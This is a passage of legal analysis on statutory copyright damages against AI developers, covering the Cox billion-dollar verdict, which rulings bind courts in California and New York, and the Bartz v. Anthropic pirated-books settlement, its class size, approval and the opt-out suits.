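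An AI developer would still have to explain why its case was as extreme. The telephone statute sets a fixed minimum for every call, but a copyright jury can usually lower an excessive total by choosing a smaller amount per work. A developer whose jury went well above $750 per work would therefore probably have to seek a remittitur first. The constitutional argument is strongest when the jury has awarded the minimum and the total is still in the billions. Of Tallman's seven factors, culpability will probably differ most between AI cases. A company that knowingly downloaded pirated books is more culpable than one that trained on articles from the open web and believed, with some judicial support, that this was fair use. Only the second resembles a caller who broke a technical rule.

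### The billion-dollar verdict against Cox

Cox is the only copyright defendant to have faced a total on the scale of the AI estimates. The company claimed that the award was the largest of its kind in history by a factor of eight (Music Business Worldwide, *Majors’ $1bn lawsuit against Cox Communications upheld by judge*). Cox no longer faces the award, but no court ruled that it was too large.

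The record companies and music publishers sued Cox for failing to act against customers who shared music. In 2013 and 2014, Cox received 163,148 infringement notices and cut off 32 customers for breaking its rules, compared with more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. The jury found Cox liable for vicarious infringement, which requires that the defendant profit directly from someone else's infringement, and for contributory infringement, which then covered a provider that knowingly kept serving repeat infringers.

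Cox asked the trial judge, Liam O'Grady, for a remittitur or a new trial. In June 2020 he refused both and let the amount per work stand, according to Nova Southeastern University's *How Cox Communications’ “Customer Safety Team” is Going to Cost it $100,000*. Cox also failed to get the number of works reduced. It said that 2,235 of the recordings duplicated compositions already on the list, and removing them would have cut the award by about $223 million at the jury's rate. But Cox had not given the jury the evidence needed to match the recordings to the compositions, and the Fourth Circuit would not let it supply that evidence after trial.

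The same court threw out the $1 billion award in February 2024. It reversed the vicarious liability finding because Cox charged its customers a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and so had not profited directly from their infringement. O'Grady had told the jurors to consider Cox's profits from the infringement when they set damages. Because the mistaken finding might have affected the amount, the appeals judges ordered a new trial on damages, in which a second jury could in principle have awarded $1 billion again.

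The case never reached a second jury. Both sides asked the Supreme Court to hear it. The Court took up only contributory infringement, according to *Cox Communications Secures Historic Supreme Court Victory in Internet Copyright Case* (2026) by Orrick, the firm that represented Cox. On March 25, 2026, it ruled unanimously for Cox. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that Cox had neither induced its customers to infringe nor provided a service tailored to infringement. The ruling removed the remaining basis for any damages.

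The size of the verdict may have influenced the justices. Mann, a law professor who covered the case for SCOTUSblog, thought the oral argument had suggested a bench "deeply skeptical" of a billion-dollar judgment. But a developer cannot cite that skepticism as a precedent for reducing damages. The holding is also of limited use to AI companies because it concerns liability for other people's infringement, and a company that trains a model does the copying itself.

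The table separates the awards that courts reduced for their size from the one that fell on liability.

| Case | Violations | Amount for each | Total | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenenbaum | 30 songs | $22,500 | $675,000 | Cut for size, then restored on appeal |
| Thomas-Rasset, third jury | 24 songs | $62,500 | $1.5 million | Cut for size; $222,000 on appeal, all the companies sought |
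| Columbia Pictures (*Krypton*) | 440 TV episodes | $72,000 | $31.7 million | Upheld |
| Cox | 10,017 musical works | $99,830 | $1 billion | Lost on liability |
| ViSalus | 1.85 million calls | $500 | $925 million | Returned to trial judge, who postponed the question |
| FreeEats | 3.2 million calls | $500 | $1.6 billion | Cut to $32 million for size |

FreeEats is the only defendant here that won a lasting reduction because the total was unconstitutional, and its case was not about copyright.

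### Which rulings bind courts in California and New York

Most of the major AI copyright suits are in California and New York. Trial judges in both states must follow *Williams* because it is a Supreme Court decision. The appeals rulings in *Golan*, *Thomas-Rasset* and *Tenenbaum* do not bind them, though lawyers may cite all three as persuasive authority.

Federal judges in California must also follow the Ninth Circuit. An AI developer sued there has a right to have the total examined as well as the rate, because Tallman based his ruling on *Williams*, which is not limited to telephone calls. Like Colloton, he declined to apply the punitive damages test directly, but he was more willing to draw on it. He wrote that proportion to the violation and the injury matters more as an award moves away from compensation and deterrence. However, the Ninth Circuit has also upheld the $31.7 million award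 to Columbia Pictures.

The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Judge Stein's court, appears to have no comparable holding. In *Parker v. Time Warner* (2003), a privacy suit by cable subscribers, it observed that combining a class action with fixed damages for each person could raise the total so far above the actual loss that it resembled punitive damages. That remark is not binding because the court was not reviewing an award, and it concerned class actions, whereas the Times is suing on its own behalf. Stein would have to decide how *Williams* applies to millions of articles, and he would reach that question only if OpenAI and Microsoft lost at trial without settling first.

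## How the estimate fared in Bartz v. Anthropic

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the best test so far of these estimates, because it ended with a public price for each work. Three authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, in August 2024. A year later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over 482,460 books, or about $3,100 each. Weeks earlier, published estimates of what it might owe had reached $900 billion.

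### Alsup's two rulings

In early 2021 Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he copied at least five million files from LibGen, a shadow library (a website that offers pirated books). In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It later bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

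In his *Order on Fair Use*, issued on June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled separately on training and on the pirated library. He called training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. He held that scanning purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced the paper copy, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had reproduced their books for users, so he did not consider its output.

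Anthropic had won the argument about training that OpenAI is still litigating with the Times, but it was still in serious trouble. The evidence on willfulness was bad for the company. Mann knew the books were pirated, and Alsup found that the company had preferred piracy to what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". It kept the files even after it had become "not so gung ho about" training on them for legal reasons. A sincere belief that training is lawful is a weak defense to a claim about how the company got the books.

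Still, the most a jury could at first have awarded the three authors in statutory damages was $900,000, because six of their books were among the pirated files. The possible award grew on July 17, when Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) let them represent other copyright owners too. The class covered anyone who owned the right to copy a book that Anthropic had taken from LibGen or PiLiMi, provided the book had a timely registration and a standard identifying number. It was the first class certified in the copyright litigation against AI companies.

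### The estimates of July 2025

Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, responded with two tables on his website, ChatGPT Is Eating the World. He multiplied class sizes from 10,000 to 6 million works by awards from $750 to $150,000, which gave totals from $7.5 million to $900 billion. He concluded that Anthropic faced "at least the potential for business-ending liability". According to news reports at the time, the company was worth about $100 billion and had yearly revenue of $3 billion.

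Lee's highest total is 120,000 times his lowest, so his tables are no use as a forecast, and he did not present them as one. He thought a class of a million or more works was probably unrealistic. Press estimates ranged more narrowly, from $1.5 billion (two million books at the $750 minimum) to $750 billion (five million at the $150,000 maximum). At that maximum, all seven million downloaded copies would come to $1.05 trillion.

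Anthropic's own lawyers also gave a very large figure, telling the Ninth Circuit that the class threatened "hundreds of billions of dollars in statutory damages", according to Law360. They were asking the court to step in before trial, so they had a strong incentive to make the danger sound as great as possible.

The more modest predictions were more accurate. Avery Williams, a lawyer at McKool Smith, told The Recorder that Anthropic might face "hundreds of thousands of infringement claims" and might soon want to settle. Experts consulted for Publishers Weekly's *Judge rules class action suit against Anthropic can proceed* (2025) spoke of a billion-dollar settlement if the authors won.

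Some commentators expected a judge to cut any enormous award, because federal judges do not like to bankrupt large companies. Lee doubted that Alsup would, since Alsup had repeatedly called the downloading "stealing". The case settled before either view was tested. A remittitur could not have taken the award below $750 a work, so the commentators' prediction also depended on how many works there were.

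### From seven million copies to 482,460 works

Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) and much of the press coverage give a figure of seven million, which counts copies, not works. Anthropic's engineers had tried to take from PiLiMi only what they had not already taken from LibGen, but many duplicates got through. An expert who checked the three pirated collections for 82 popular titles found 65 in one, 70 in another and 78 in the third. Alsup allowed only one recovery per work, so duplicates could not add to the damages. Anthropic's brief had based its damages estimate on five million unique works.

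Alsup left Books3 out of the class. Its files came without a catalog, and some had names like "math", which made it too hard to tell whose books they were. He also left out the scanned books, because he had already ruled that scanning them was fair use.

The class definition removed most of the rest. Each book needed an ISBN or the Amazon equivalent, and its owner had to have registered it within five years of publication, which makes the registration presumptively valid. The registration also had to be early enough to allow statutory damages. There appears to be no published breakdown of how many books each condition removed. The registration requirement probably removed the most, because about a third of LibGen's books are not in English and few foreign publishers would have had a reason to register with the U.S. Copyright Office.

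The final Works List has 482,460 entries, each with its own registration number. That is 7% of the seven million copies and less than a tenth of Anthropic's five million works. The theoretical maximum fell proportionally, from $1.05 trillion to about $72 billion, although no court had changed the amount a jury could award for a book.

With the number of works settled, the rates from Thomas-Rasset's case produce these totals:

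| Amount per work | Source of the rate | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Statutory minimum | $362 million |
| $2,250 | Judge Davis's reduced award | $1.09 billion |
| **$3,109** | **Bartz settlement** | **$1.5 billion** |
| $9,250 | First Thomas-Rasset jury | $4.46 billion |
| $62,500 | Third Thomas-Rasset jury | $30.2 billion |
| $80,000 | Second Thomas-Rasset jury | $38.6 billion |
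| $150,000 | Statutory maximum | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about 2% of the theoretical maximum. It is closest to the $2,250 per song that Davis thought was the most Thomas-Rasset should pay, but that is probably a coincidence, because a settlement depends on both the chance of losing and the size of the likely award, and many combinations give the same figure. The price would have been fair if Anthropic saw a one-in-three chance of owing $9,250 a book, or a 4% chance of owing $80,000.

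Anthropic is less likely to have expected the minimum award. Alsup described $750 as the most common award in copyright cases, but at that rate even a certain loss would have cost the company $362 million. It settled for more than four times as much, which makes sense only if it thought a far larger verdict was possible or put a very high value on ending the case.

### Why Anthropic settled before an appeal

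A company that faces thousands of separate suits can adjust after the first few verdicts, but in a class action one trial decides all the claims. Applied to the Works List, the first Thomas-Rasset jury's award per song would come to $4.46 billion and the second jury's to $38.6 billion.

Appealing afterward would also have been expensive. A defendant that wants to delay payment during an appeal normally has to post a bond for the full judgment, unless the judge makes an exception. The bond typically costs 1% to 2% of the judgment each year, or $45 million to $89 million at the first jury's rate. Collateral would have been the bigger problem, because the bond issuer usually wants assets worth the full judgment. At the second jury's rate, that would have been more than twice the roughly $17 billion Anthropic had raised by July 2025.

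Anthropic had one chance to avoid the trial, which was to appeal the class certification immediately. Rule 23(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party request such an appeal, but the court can refuse to hear it. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit for one, and both sides had finished their briefs when they signed a term sheet in August 2025. A win could have shrunk the case back to six books. If the court had declined to hear the appeal, Anthropic would have faced a jury in December and been in a much weaker negotiating position.

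The authors also had reasons to settle. Alsup thought their case on the downloading was strong but not certain to succeed, and the Ninth Circuit might have disagreed with him about fair use. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria had considered Meta's downloading together with the training it served, an approach much more favorable to the developer. Anthropic could also have challenged a huge verdict under the due process limit. That limit probably reduced the settlement amount even though no court applied it.

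### The dispute over certification

Anthropic's main objection was that nobody could work out who owned millions of books in a single trial. Its lawyers said each book raised its own questions about ownership, registration and damages. One of them, Douglas Winthrop, also argued that authors did not need a class action, because statutory damages are "designed to give litigation value to each individual case" (Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*). This argument has some merit, since courts usually allow class actions because each person's claim is too small to be worth suing over, and a claim worth up to $150,000 is not obviously small.

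The Computer & Communications Industry Association and another technology trade group supported the company's petition. They told the Ninth Circuit that classes of this size would push AI developers to settle before any appeals court had decided the fair use questions. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work read widely, joined library groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in a separate brief, which said Alsup had barely asked who the class members were or whether they wanted the suit. Rights in older books may be split between heirs and defunct publishers, and some academic authors are happy for AI companies to use their work.

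Alsup had answered many of these points in advance. Authors who wanted Anthropic to have their books for free could opt out of the class and license them at no charge. He made the plaintiffs compile a list of every book, and he noted that the two sides could identify files by their hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that are the same for identical files. Anthropic's expert had pointed to only ten LibGen files, out of five million, that contained no book. On ownership, Alsup predicted from fifty years of experience that authors and publishers would rarely fight over the money, because they are in business together. If he was wrong, he could decertify the class. He wrote that the alternative to a class action was "millions of separate lawsuits with millions of juries".

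The settlement has largely borne out Alsup's prediction that the owners could be found. For 99.5% of the listed works, the administrator sent notices to people connected with the work that did not bounce. But the list contained books with good records, so the result is weak evidence about the older and more obscure works that worried Authors Alliance. Alsup's prediction about disputes looks less secure. The administrator has extended the first period for resolving disagreements from 30 to 60 days, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, and warns that some may take longer. Class members also keep asking how co-owners should divide a payment, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026).

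### The settlement that the court approved

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She noted that $3,000 a work was four times the statutory minimum. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%. Only 350 owners had validly opted out on time, which removed 1,802 works from the settlement.

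More than twenty class members and others complained that $1.5 billion was too little, and several pointed to the $150,000 maximum. Martínez-Olguín overruled all their objections. She wrote that they had not made "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards of a trial", quoting a ruling on a Facebook privacy settlement. The judge in that case had also warned that a multibillion-dollar verdict could endanger a class because it might violate due process.

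She awarded the lawyers $101.6 million, after they had asked first for $300 million and then for $187.5 million. After these fees and other costs, about $3,100 remains for each claimed work, not counting interest. The author and publisher usually share that amount.

In return for Anthropic's $1.5 billion, the class gave up claims over past copying and training, but only for books on the Works List. Class members can still sue over anything Claude produces and over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. Owners of unlisted books kept all their claims, though most of them probably cannot seek statutory damages. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, subject to any legal duty to preserve them.

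The parties agree that the settlement has taken effect, as long as no court allows a late appeal. The only known appeal is over fees, with two law firms seeking a share of the award, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. The administrator planned to send the first payments in the week of November 23, 2026. The Authors Guild told its members in *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that they would at first receive only about 70% of what they were due.

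### The authors who opted out

In *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, 102 of the authors who left the class are suing over 875 works. At the settlement's rate, those works would bring $2.7 million. Statutory damages could range from about $656,000 to $131 million, so the authors are counting on a jury to award well above the minimum.

Anthropic has asked the court to dismiss the case, and the court had not ruled as of October 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026), the company argues that most of the claims were filed too late, that 67 of the works are registered to someone else and that eight were part of the Bartz settlement. The authors also accuse Anthropic of distributing their books, because BitTorrent, the program it used, can upload pieces of a file while downloading the rest. Anthropic replies that they have identified "no work, no recipient, and no completed transfer".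 The court in Thomas-Rasset set aside the first verdict over much the same question.

In another opt-out suit, *Carreyrou v. Anthropic*, the parties have chosen private mediation and asked for a deadline of June 14, 2027. According to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026), the court requires parties to choose a process of this kind, so the choice is not a sign that they are close to settling. Neither suit has yet produced an award to compare with $3,109.

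### The campaign to limit statutory damages

CCIA and Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, campaigned in 2025 to limit statutory damages. Rightsholders defend the damages as a deterrent, and the figures in *Bartz* support that argument. If Anthropic had bought every book on the Works List at $20 each, it would have spent less than $10 million. A company that owed only the purchase price could pirate everything and pay only if it was caught.

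The industry has a better argument about how the awards add up. Lowering the maximum would not have helped Anthropic much, since even at $30,000 a work it could have owed $14.5 billion. Lowering the minimum would matter more to OpenAI, which could owe the Times $4.5 billion even if a jury awarded the minimum for every work. A cap on the total, like the one Congress set for class actions against debt collectors, would protect both companies, but a company that reached the cap would owe nothing more for pirating additional books.
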